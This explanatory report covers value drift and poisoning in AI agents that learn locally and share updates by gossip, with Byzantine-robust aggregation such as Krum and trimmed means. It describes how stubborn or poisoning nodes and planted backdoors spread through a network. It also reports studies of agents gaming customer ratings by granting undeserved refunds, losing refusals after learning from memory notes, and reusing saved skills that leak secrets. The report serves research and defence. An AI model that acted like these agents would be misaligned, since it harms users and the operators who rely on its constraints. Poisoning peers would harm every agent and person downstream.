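# Value drift and poisoning when AI agents learn locally and share updates peer to peer

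## How agents learn from one another without a central server

An AI agent is a program, built around a trained model, that carries out tasks with some independence, such as fixing software or answering a company's customers. The model today is usually a large language model. Developers normally train it and freeze it before release, but some agents keep learning from their work afterwards, and some of these share what they learn with other agents. Sharing directly, without a central computer that collects and redistributes the lessons, is called peer-to-peer or decentralised learning. Each agent in such a network is a node, or peer, and whatever it sends for others to learn from is an update.

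Learning without a central server lets agents keep their raw data local, and no single machine's failure can stop the whole network. But it also removes the one place where somebody could check every update before it reached the other agents. An agent that has learned something harmful, by accident or by someone's design, can pass it to its neighbours, which can pass it on in turn. Whether the group keeps its safety behaviour depends a good deal on how the agents share updates.

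### One machine, a server, a network

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them through many small steps. At each step, the computer measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how to shift each parameter to reduce that error (the gradient), and changes the parameters slightly in that direction. Training on one machine, or on many synchronised processors in one data centre, produces a single model that its developer can test before anyone uses it.

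Federated learning spreads training over many devices but keeps a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for data that people would rather not upload from their phones. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and starts the next round from the average. As McMahan and colleagues pointed out, users still have to trust the server to some extent. In this basic scheme, the server receives every update and could inspect them, although it doesn't need to.

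Averaging two neural networks doesn't always produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged them parameter by parameter. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full data set than either original network. Agents developed from the same base model share a starting point in this sense, while agents built on different models don't and have to learn from one another in other ways.

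In peer-to-peer learning, nodes average their weights with their neighbours' instead of sending them to a central server. Some systems are only partly decentralised. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet, outside contributors send in their weights, but only the organiser's nodes average them.

### The learning cycle

*Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2019) gives pseudocode for a cycle of local learning, sending and merging. Each node starts with its own model. At regular intervals, it picks another node and sends it a copy of its current model. The receiving node merges the copy with its own model, usually by averaging the parameters, and then trains the merged model on its local data. Nodes don't wait for one another, and none has a view of the whole network.

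In their version, the average gives more weight to the model that has trained on more examples. If the local model has trained on t examples and the incoming one on t_r, the incoming one gets the weight t_r/(t + t_r). The sender supplies t_r along with the model, and no step in the cycle checks it.

Hegedűs and colleagues compared gossip learning, which uses no server, with federated learning under the same communication budget. They simulated networks of 100 and 1,000 nodes, based partly on real records of when smartphones were charging and online. Gossip learning did about as well overall, and better wherever the training data were spread evenly over the nodes. The models were simple linear classifiers, so the result provides little evidence about large neural networks, but it shows that learning can work without a server.

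### The gossip update

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the merging step as follows:

x_i ← x_i − η Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

Here x_i is the list of parameters that node i holds, and x_j is the list that its neighbour j sends. The difference x_i − x_j is their disagreement. The weight w_ij, which is zero for nodes that have no link, sets how much the link between i and j counts. The sign Σ_j means "add up over all neighbours j", and η (eta) is a step size that controls how far the node moves in one round. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old x_i. In words, each node moves some way towards its neighbours, and further towards those it disagrees with most or weights most heavily. Rearranging the terms gives

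x_i ← (1 − η Σ_j w_ij) x_i + η Σ_j w_ij x_j

which is a weighted average of the node's own parameters and its neighbours'.

Suppose every node is honest, a chain of links joins any two of them, and each link has the same weight in both directions (w_ij = w_ji). In each round, the link between i and j adds η w_ij (x_j − x_i) to node i and subtracts the same amount from node j. The total over the network, and therefore the average, stays constant while the disagreements shrink. If all nodes end up holding the same values, those values must be the average of what the nodes began with.

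How fast the agents approach the average depends on the shape of the network. The Laplacian matrix of a graph is a square table that records its links. The entry for two different nodes i and j is −w_ij, and the entry for node i with itself is the sum of its link weights. The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, μ2, is called the algebraic connectivity. It is zero if the network is split into separate pieces, small if only a few weak links hold it together, and large if it is densely linked. As long as η is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue, each round shrinks the total squared distance from the average to at most 1 − ημ2 times its previous value.

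Suppose four honest nodes are all linked to one another, and three hold the value 0 while one holds 10. With w_ij = 1 and η = 1/4, each node takes the plain average of all four values. After one round they all hold 2.5 and stay there.

In actual learning, each node trains on its own data between merges, so the target keeps changing. The copies stay close to one another but don't quite become equal.

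### From averaging thermometers to training language models

Gossip averaging predates its use in machine learning. In *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006) considered networks such as a field of cheap sensors that measure a temperature with some noise and must compute the average reading. A sensor wakes at a random moment and contacts a neighbour, and both replace their values with the average of the two. The speed of convergence again depends on an eigenvalue, this time the second-largest of the matrix that describes an average exchange.

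In *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011) had nodes exchange models rather than measurements such as temperatures. They considered an extreme case in which each node holds a single data record that may not leave it. Models moved between nodes at random, learned from the one record at each node, and were averaged when they reached the same node. They showed that, for some linear models, the average gives the same prediction as a weighted vote among all the models that went into it, so a single message can carry the influence of many earlier models without growing longer. However, the average keeps no record of what each node contributed, which becomes a problem if some nodes are dishonest. The method still worked in simulations where the network lost half of all messages and severely delayed the rest.

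Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), in *NoLoCo*, later trained language models of up to 6.8 billion parameters by having copies of each model average their weights in random pairs. On a collection of Reddit posts, their largest model reached a perplexity of 17.5 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), compared with 18.0 for a method that averages all copies at once and 16.1 for conventional training in lockstep. The copies drifted apart early in training, when the learning steps were large, and drew together again as the steps shrank. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, reduced the data sent in each exchange. Their 32 copies of a 134-million-parameter model sent only selected parameters, to peers that changed from round to round, and ended with a lower error than copies trained with the other decentralised methods in the comparison.

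Both projects aimed to make training cheaper among cooperating machines, an easier setting than a network of deployed agents with different owners. They still show that gossip is a workable way to train language models.

### What the agents send

Updates come in three kinds, and the kind decides what a receiver can do with them.

The gossip formula applies to weights. For large models, nodes often exchange an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), devices that join and leave the network alternate between a few steps of local training and merging their adapters with their neighbours'.

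If two nodes merge their adapters by averaging their B matrices and their A matrices separately, the product of the averages contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair matrices that were never trained together. *Stabilizing Decentralized Federated Fine-Tuning via Topology-Aware Alternating LoRA* (2026) attributes training instability to such terms. One remedy is to freeze a common A and exchange only B. In *RW-LoRA*, Chen, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) avoid merging by passing a single adapter from node to node, with each node training it in turn. This reduces communication, but whichever node is training the adapter holds the group's only copy.

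An agent can share answers sampled from its model, usually with the questions they respond to. The receiver trains on all the answers or only on those it judges good. Because the agents do not average their models, the two models can have quite different designs. The receiver's training procedure determines how much the answers change its model.

Written skills and records are instructions for a task, notes on what worked, or logs of what an agent did. The receiving agent stores them and reads them when they seem relevant, which can change its behaviour immediately without changing its parameters. In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose that agents spread this kind of knowledge by gossip, where each agent tells a few random peers, who then tell a few more. They present a research agenda without experiments, and concede that gossip spreads false or malicious information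 as readily as true information. They suggest that agents adopt only information that passes an integrity check or that several peers confirm.

People can read answers and records but not a list of a billion numbers. However, two paragraphs cannot be averaged, and the mathematics of gossip does not apply to them.

### What it means to keep a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a behaviour the agent should keep whatever else it learns. To make this measurable, take a fixed set of harmful requests and let s_i be the share of them that node i refuses. Choose a floor, say 95%. The group keeps the constraint if the lowest s_i in the network stays at or above the floor, round after round. (The test needs some ordinary requests too, since a node that refused everything would score perfectly.)

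The lowest refusal rate among the agents matters because a user deals with one agent at a time. If 99 agents refuse 99% of harmful requests and one refuses none, the average is still 98%, but anyone who wants help with something harmful only needs to find that one agent. Testing a single agent is also not enough, because each agent's copy of the model is different. Without a central server, it is unclear who would test them all.

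Value drift is a lasting change in an agent's safety-relevant behaviour caused by its own continued learning. It can weaken a constraint without any attacker. Poisoning is the deliberate sending of data or updates meant to make other nodes learn unwanted behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes poisoning that makes models worse, which ordinary accuracy tests reveal, from poisoning that plants a backdoor. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a refusal test that never includes the trigger will miss it.

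A Byzantine node may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. Researchers usually assume that such nodes know the whole network and can work together. The definition covers faults as well as malice. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and biased data samples among the practical causes. The definition is deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that works against Byzantine nodes also works against milder problems.

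### One stubborn node

A node needs very little of this freedom to defeat plain averaging. In the four-node example, the three honest nodes again start at 0 and the fourth at 10, but now the fourth ignores its neighbours and reports 10 in every round. After the first round the honest nodes hold 2.5, as before, but the fourth still reports 10. The honest nodes therefore move to 4.375 in the second round and about 5.8 in the third. Each round closes a quarter of their remaining gap to 10, so after t rounds they hold 10 × (1 − 0.75^t), which is about 9.4 after ten rounds.

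*Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz, 2013) calls such a node stubborn and describes ordinary gossip algorithms as "entirely ruled by unreliable agents". A large honest majority slows the drift but does not prevent it. With 99 honest nodes and one stubborn node, all linked, each round closes a hundredth of the remaining gap between the honest nodes' average and the stubborn node's value. The honest nodes take about 69 rounds to go halfway and about 300 to go 95% of the way, but they still converge on the stubborn node's value. This happens because that value never changes, whereas the argument for convergence relied on every gain at one end of a link being matched by a loss at the other.

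Blanchard and colleagues proved that when a server merges updates by any weighted sum, a single Byzantine node that knows what the others will send can make the sum come out at any value in one round. The same arithmetic applies when a node averages what its neighbours send. Robust aggregation counters this with merging rules that limit how far a bounded number of Byzantine nodes can move the result.

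No merging rule can entirely exclude a node that lies about its starting value. Suppose the fourth node's true value is 0, but it claims to start at 10 and then follows the protocol faithfully. All the nodes settle at 2.5. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) lists this among the fundamental limits of distributed algorithms, because only the node itself knows its starting value and the others can never detect the lie. The liar does less damage than a stubborn node because its false value counts only once.

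The example leaves out local learning, which can pull honest nodes back toward 0. If each honest node's own training moves it a tenth of the way back to 0 after every merge, the three nodes settle at about 6.9 instead of rising to 10. Local learning therefore helps somewhat, provided the local data are relevant to the behaviour in question. An agent that works mostly on spreadsheets may see no harmful requests. Its training then does nothing to restore its refusals, and plain averaging can shift them all the way to 10.

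## Value drift: how an agent's own learning can weaken its safety behaviour

Working mostly on spreadsheets may leave an agent's refusals intact, but it does nothing to maintain them. Other ordinary learning can weaken them: agents that trained on coding problems, or only kept notes on how they had solved them, became more willing to help with harmful requests. In a peer-to-peer network, such an agent is honest and follows the protocol but still sends its neighbours a less safe model than the one it started with.

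### What counts as drift

Value drift is the lasting change that an agent's own learning makes in its safety behaviour. Researchers can measure it by giving node i the same harmful requests before it starts learning and after t rounds, then comparing the refusal rates s_i(0) and s_i(t). The difference has to be larger than chance would produce. With a random sample of 160 requests and a true refusal rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a fall of two points could easily be chance. The change also has to last into a new session, because a user can persuade an agent to do something within one conversation without teaching it anything. Finally, a copy of the agent that does the same work with its learning switched off should not change. If it does, something else is responsible, such as new instructions from the operator.

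Testing the agent on a fixed set of requests separates changes in the agent from changes in what users ask. If an agent refuses 5% of its users' requests in March and 1% in June, the drop may come from users making fewer harmful requests, with no change in the agent.

Testing for drift also requires testing ordinary work, because an agent that has become worse at everything may fail to refuse a harmful request simply because it no longer understands it. If its ordinary work stays good while it refuses fewer harmful requests, drift is the better description. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since recognising a harmful request is itself a skill, and an agent can lose only that skill. Such a loss counts as drift here because the user gets the harmful answer either way.

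Poisoning differs from drift in that someone chose the agent's experience in order to change the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates threats whose payload is in the training data or the weights from threats with no discrete payload. An investigator who suspects poisoning can at least look for the payload, but with drift, every item the agent learned from may be individually harmless. Standard tests can also easily miss drift. Among the 116 papers in the survey, which runs to April 2026, no benchmark covered harm that builds up over several sessions.

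### When the new job calls for fewer refusals

Suppose a company moves its general-purpose agent to a hospital's poisons desk, where doctors need to know which doses are lethal. The agent learns from the work, and its refusal rate on the fixed test falls from 98% to 88% because it now answers the tenth of the test requests that concern poisons. It would be odd to object to this change, since the agent's job requires it. But it still fits the literal definition of value drift, because it is lasting, concerns safety and comes from the agent's own learning.

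A single refusal rate can't show whether an agent has drifted, because the right answer depends on both the request and the setting. If the agent answers questions about doses at the poisons desk, as it would have done from the start, and still refuses them from an anonymous member of the public, its behaviour in each setting is unchanged. Its refusal rate fell only because the testers switched settings. If the agent now answers the public too, it has drifted, however well it serves the doctors.

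A harder case is an agent that used to refuse doctors and has learned not to. If the operator had decided that doctors should get these answers, the constraint changed and the agent adapted to it. The operator should write a new test for the job before looking at the results, since otherwise any fall in refusals can be mistaken for adaptation. But if the agent learned this because doctors gave frank answers high ratings, it has drifted, even if the operator would have approved. The same ratings would have rewarded some answers that the operator would not approve. So the definition of drift should also require that the people responsible for the constraint did not decide on the change.

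The distinction matters more in a network, because an adapter transfers the new behaviour without the circumstances that justified it. A homework tutor that merges the hospital agent's adapter may become more willing to discuss lethal doses with children.

### Self-training, memory and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran before-and-after tests on several self-improving agents. They call any undesirable outcome of self-improvement "misevolution", a broader term than value drift. They describe an agent as having four parts that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows for a task). After each task, an update rule changes one or more of these parts based on what the agent did and the feedback it received. The designers usually choose the rule that gives the highest total score on the tasks, so safety affects the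 choice only if the score includes it.

To study changes to the model, Shao and colleagues examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from whether the solutions run correctly, without any supplied training examples. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and gave them 400 harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the self-made problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the starting models were base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment only partly measures the loss of trained refusals. SEAgent, a computer-use agent, is a clearer example because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before its self-training. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

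Memory had a larger effect, without any change to the model's parameters. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through 50 real software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave the agent these notes and asked it to write 160 pieces of malicious software. Without the notes, it had refused 99.4% of the requests. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it wrote code that was incomplete or irrelevant. The researchers compared the agent's own notes only with having no notes, so we can't tell whether the content of the lessons mattered or whether any few pages of coding advice would have had the same effect.

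In the workflow result, an automatic optimiser searched for the best way to arrange calls to a model on harmless programming exercises. The workflow it produced calls the model three times, and a further step picks the best answer. With this workflow, refusals of the malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selecting step tended to pick more detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If the three attempts were independent and any compliant answer always won, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, with a probability of 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Real attempts at the same request are far from independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation explains how an agent can become much less safe without any change to its model.

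Shao and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. They told the memory agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and they instructed the workflow's selection step to pay attention to safety.

| | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
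| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminders restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. For one of the self-trained models, brief extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

The tests of tools are less clearly examples of drift, because they revealed serious weaknesses that the agents had from the start. Agents wrote tools with security flaws and reused them in about two-thirds of cases, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of outside software projects that contained hidden malicious code.

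### A sudden collapse

Drift can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation, storing its actions and the customers' ratings, and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted a refund that the customer had no good claim to, and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. A single success was apparently enough to cause the collapse, a pattern quite different from the slow decline under self-training. However, ten queries is a small test, and the explanation rests on reading the logs.

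In a related experiment, the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves, giving each of 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance a record of past actions and ratings that made some shortcut look successful. In the medical example, past reassurance had seemed to work, and the agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the history and in none without it. The experiment shows that agents follow a misleading history, but because the researchers wrote the histories, it does not measure how often agents would produce one themselves.

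Sudden drift is worse than gradual drift for a network that tests its members at intervals, because a gradual decline leaves time to notice. An agent that passes its test at round 50 and then loses its safety behaviour can send several bad updates before the next test at round 60.

Shao and colleagues hypothesise three underlying causes: shallow safety training, too much trust in unverified information (including the agent's own past), and feedback that strengthens the agent's preference for reaching the goal with each round. The self-training result is consistent with shallow safety training, and the partial success of the reminders suggests that misplaced trust in memory explains some of the loss there.

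### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

Many agents now save what worked as a written skill and look it up when a similar task comes up. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent saves a skill from a harmful task. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts. The agent looks up the skill and writes a script that leaks the new project's secrets. Mao, Zhao and colleagues call this skill misevolution.

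For this to happen, the agent must write the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieve that skill for a later task, and carry it out. Mao and colleagues call these steps gates and record each one separately. Their test has 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. Within a sequence, blocks of three malicious tasks alternate with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent may revise its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and take place in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers erase all files, running programs and conversation, keeping only the skill library. They say misevolution has occurred if the final library contains an unsafe skill, the agent retrieves it for a task in the new session, and the agent does more harm on that task than it would with its original library.

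The study tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with six methods for writing skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. These differences show why it is worth measuring the gates separately. For example, one method, SkillOpt, wrote extremely general unsafe skills on OpenClaw, but the agent never retrieved them and did no harm. Someone who read only the skill library would have rated that combination among the worst, while someone who watched only the new session would have thought it safe. Learning improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who chose a method by usefulness alone could easily choose a dangerous one. All four agents ran on the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the differences between agents come from the software around it.

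Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the nine malicious tasks in each sequence, which this report classes as poisoning. They conclude that the risk "comes from skill evolution itself", but when they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones in a control experiment, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, not far above the near-zero rate of agents that learned no skills. In a separate test on two of the combinations, harm occurred in 16.0% of new-session tasks even after no malicious tasks, rising to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. That 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the control, in which the same two combinations averaged 4.0%. The control deserves more weight because it covers all 21 combinations. If the control is right, skill-writing preserves and spreads unsafe experience very effectively but seldom creates it when the tasks are harmless.

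Their remedy, SafeEvolve, acts when the agent writes a skill and again when it retrieves one. At writing time, a critic model reads the proposed skill and its history, gives the skill a risk score between 0 and 1, and flags unsafe passages. A second model may delete those passages or narrow an overly general rule, but may not add text. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with its score attached. At retrieval time, the system ranks skills by estimated usefulness minus risk. Whenever a task ends in harm, the system adds a mark to every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it removes skills with too many marks from the library.

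On OpenClaw, averaged over two skill-writing methods, SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% and the retrieval of unsafe skills from 35.3% to 8.7%. The agent also completed fewer of the harmless tasks in the new session, 40.7% instead of 53.3%, because deleting the unsafe step sometimes removes a useful one. With a variant that first replays a shortened skill on harmless tasks and keeps it only if it still works, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the harmless tasks.

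SecureClaw, an existing set of fixed security rules for OpenClaw, did almost as well at 4.7% harm, with a completion rate of 60.0%. Each figure comes from 150 new-session runs, so the difference in harm between SecureClaw and SafeEvolve is a single run. SafeEvolve's main advantage is in the skill library, because agents under SecureClaw still retrieved unsafe skills in 24.7% of tasks, though they acted on them less often. This hardly matters for an agent that keeps its skills to itself, but it matters much more if the agent shares them with peers that lack the same rules.

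### Must a closed society lose its safety?

All these results concern particular agents. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that no society of agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated from the outside world and preserve its safety all at once. Their argument has five premises.

1. Safety is a matter of probabilities. There is an ideal distribution π\* that gives every possible text the probability it should have by human standards, and nearly all of this probability lies on a set of safe texts. P_t is the distribution from which the agents actually produce their training texts in round t. Its distance from the ideal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π\*‖P_t) = Σ_z π\*(z) log(π\*(z)/P_t(z)), which is zero when the two agree.
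2. The agents learn only from their own output. In each round they generate N texts, possibly filter them by a rule of their own, and then train to make those texts more probable.
3. The society is isolated. Given the agents' present parameters, their next parameters do not depend on π\*, so no person and no outside data correct them.
4. Samples are finite. A kind of text with probability p is missing from a round with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/1000 and N = 1000, that is 37%.
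5. Neglected behaviour decays. If neither a kind of text nor anything like it appears in the sample, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term.

Isolation implies that the agents' parameters can never gain information about π\*, since processing cannot add information about a source that the agents no longer consult. The last two premises imply that once the agents have almost stopped producing some kind of safe text, it will often be missing from their training data and will tend to become rarer still. The probability it loses must shift to unsafe texts or to other safe texts, and Wang and colleagues show that the divergence grows in both cases.

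The mechanism is plausible. In a society where nobody asks for anything harmful, refusals are likely to be missing from the text that agents learn from. The argument depends heavily on the premise that unused behaviour decays. A network could in principle keep such behaviour intact, but the coding models that lost safety while practising on harmless problems are some evidence for decay.

This does not prove that safety must vanish, because information that cannot increase may still stay constant. The theorem also applies only once the agents have nearly abandoned some safe behaviour, and its premises do not imply that they will reach that stage. The formal corollary is therefore that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, although the paper's title uses "always".

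Measuring safety by divergence can also make a harmless agent look much less safe than a harmful one. Suppose the ideal response to a harmful request is one of two polite refusals, each used half the time. An agent that always refuses, but uses one of the two wordings 99% of the time, has a divergence of about 1.61. An agent that uses both wordings equally, but complies with a fifth of the requests, has a divergence of only about 0.22. So even where the theorem applies, growing divergence may mean only that the agents have become repetitive, and it need not bring any node below its refusal floor.

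The argument also does not rule out a society that keeps a frozen copy of its original model and tests its members against it. The copy adds no new information about π\*, so the society remains isolated, but it preserves the information the society started with. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that every agent retrains in every round. Wang and colleagues propose regularly comparing agents with the original model and returning to an earlier version when the gap grows too large. They also propose outside checks on the training texts, occasional outside data and pruning memories. If the comparison with the original model works, a society can limit its losses while remaining isolated.

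They also ran an experiment in which agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, went through 20 rounds of learning from one another, either by reinforcement learning or by collecting shared memories. Under a standard attack designed to break refusals, the average harmfulness of the reinforcement-learning agents' answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the agents with shared memories, but they lost more accuracy on factual questions. These results are in the predicted direction, but a score of 3.6 means that the attack was already succeeding before the agents had learned anything. Both groups were also isolated, so the experiment cannot show that isolation caused the changes.

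### Was the forum closed?

Most of the paper's examples come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed society without human intervention and interpret its agents' posts as the predicted decay. Other studies of the forum contradict both claims.

People shaped what the agents did from the start. According to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), the agents' owners wrote the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules, and people could also post directly through an agent's account. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to estimate how common human involvement was. Agents that wake on a schedule post at regular intervals, while agents prompted by hand post irregularly. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular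 enough to suggest human influence, with the rest in between. Timing is indirect evidence, and Li's account of a 44-hour shutdown of the site is not quite consistent, since one passage has the human-run accounts returning first and another has the scheduled ones. But Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found another sign of human operators, a peak in activity during North American and European business hours.

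This makes some of the paper's main cases look doubtful. Wang and colleagues present Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, as a shared delusion of the agents, but Li traced its founding post to an account with irregular timing. Their example of agents flattering one another into extremism is a call for machines to free themselves, which other agents applauded. Its author, WinWard, was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments on the site, almost all on a single day. Li concluded that the four accounts were part of a coordinated bot farm.

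The forum also lacked the learning loop that the theorem describes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents fetched new instructions from the platform every 30 minutes, and that their behaviour shifted at once when the platform changed a hard rule such as a posting limit. It describes the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, whereas *When Agents Talk* mentions a memory file that gave them some continuity. Neither study describes agents retraining their models on forum posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that many of the agents also had jobs elsewhere, as personal assistants or programmers.

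*When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, mostly for manipulative or abusive language, and 1.48% as malicious. These figures don't show whether behaviour worsened over time, and the evidence on trends is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the average tone of posts became much less positive within 48 hours, as thousands of new agents arrived. Over the same nine-day data set, the share of content that their detector flagged as an attack fell from a peak of 20% on the second day to about 4%. Posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1. When agents replied to attacks, 7.5% of the replies were defensive and 4.9% compliant. This evidence neither supports nor refutes the theorem, because the forum was not isolated and did not retrain its agents.

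Outside feedback does not guarantee that an agent will keep its safety constraints. The customer-service agent received feedback from customers in every round, and it learned to give away refunds from a customer's rating. Feedback protects a safety constraint only if it carries information about that constraint. Unlike a satisfaction score, a regular test of refusals provides that information. If most agents in a network learn from the same kind of score, they may all drift the same way, and averaging their models would then preserve the change.

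## Byzantine-robust aggregation on a network: the rules and their guarantees

Robust aggregation rules are meant to stop a few nodes, or a single stubborn one, from pulling all the others along. Because they favour updates close to the majority's, they preserve a change when most agents drift the same way, just as plain averaging does. Researchers first designed these rules for a central server. Without one, each node has to apply a rule to whatever its neighbours send, and its protection depends on how the network is linked.

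### Krum

No weighted sum with fixed weights can resist even one Byzantine node, so a robust rule has to weight the updates according to their content. Blanchard and colleagues considered picking the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That rule withstands one Byzantine node but not two. Suppose five honest nodes send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two Byzantine nodes send 100 and 19.2. The sum of squared distances is smallest for the value closest to the average of all seven. The 100 raises that average to about 19.2, so the server picks the other Byzantine value.

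Their solution, Krum, scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and at most f are Byzantine. More distant updates don't affect the score. The server uses the update with the lowest score, and ties go to the worker with the lowest number. In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each score uses the three nearest values. The values 2, 3 and 4 each score 6, while 19.2 scores about 690. The server can still choose a Byzantine update, but only if it lies close to several honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if 2f + 2 < n, and the honest gradients don't scatter too widely, the chosen update points on average in roughly the right direction.

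Krum keeps only one update. Its variant MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and usually works better in practice. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and showed that its error bounds are never worse than Krum's.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the values the workers sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. For the seven values above, the median is 4. Trimming two values from each end leaves 3, 4 and 5, whose average is also 4. The honest average is 3, so both results are off by 1, but they are within the range of the honest values. The median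 always stays within that range as long as Byzantine workers are a minority.

This protection holds for one parameter at a time and is weaker for whole models. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is neither their average nor any of the vectors they sent.

Robustness alone is easy to achieve. As Yin and colleagues point out, a server that always outputs zero is immune to attack and learns nothing. They therefore asked how accurate a robust method can be. Suppose m workers hold n examples each, all honest workers draw their examples from the same source, and a share α of the workers is Byzantine. For a standard class of learning problems, no method can push the error below the order of

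α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error the attackers add, which doesn't shrink as more workers join if the attackers' share stays the same. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more workers. With 100 workers, a tenth of them Byzantine, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 workers and the same share, the first term is ten times the second. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median if each worker holds at least about as many examples as there are workers.

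### A common yardstick

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares such rules by a single number, κ (kappa). A rule has robustness κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, whatever the b Byzantine workers out of n send. A smaller κ is better, but it can never be less than b/(n − 2b). This minimum rises from 0.125 when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine to 1 at a third and 4.5 at 45%, so protection gets much worse well before the breakdown point. With a server, that point is one half, where the minimum becomes infinite.

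A particular rule's κ can be far above the theoretical minimum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified Krum has κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, this is 6.75, or 54 times the minimum. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors may be much smaller.

The definition also implies that attackers can distort the output only when honest updates differ. If all honest updates are identical, their variance is zero and the output equals their shared value, whatever the attackers send.

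### Nearest-neighbour averaging

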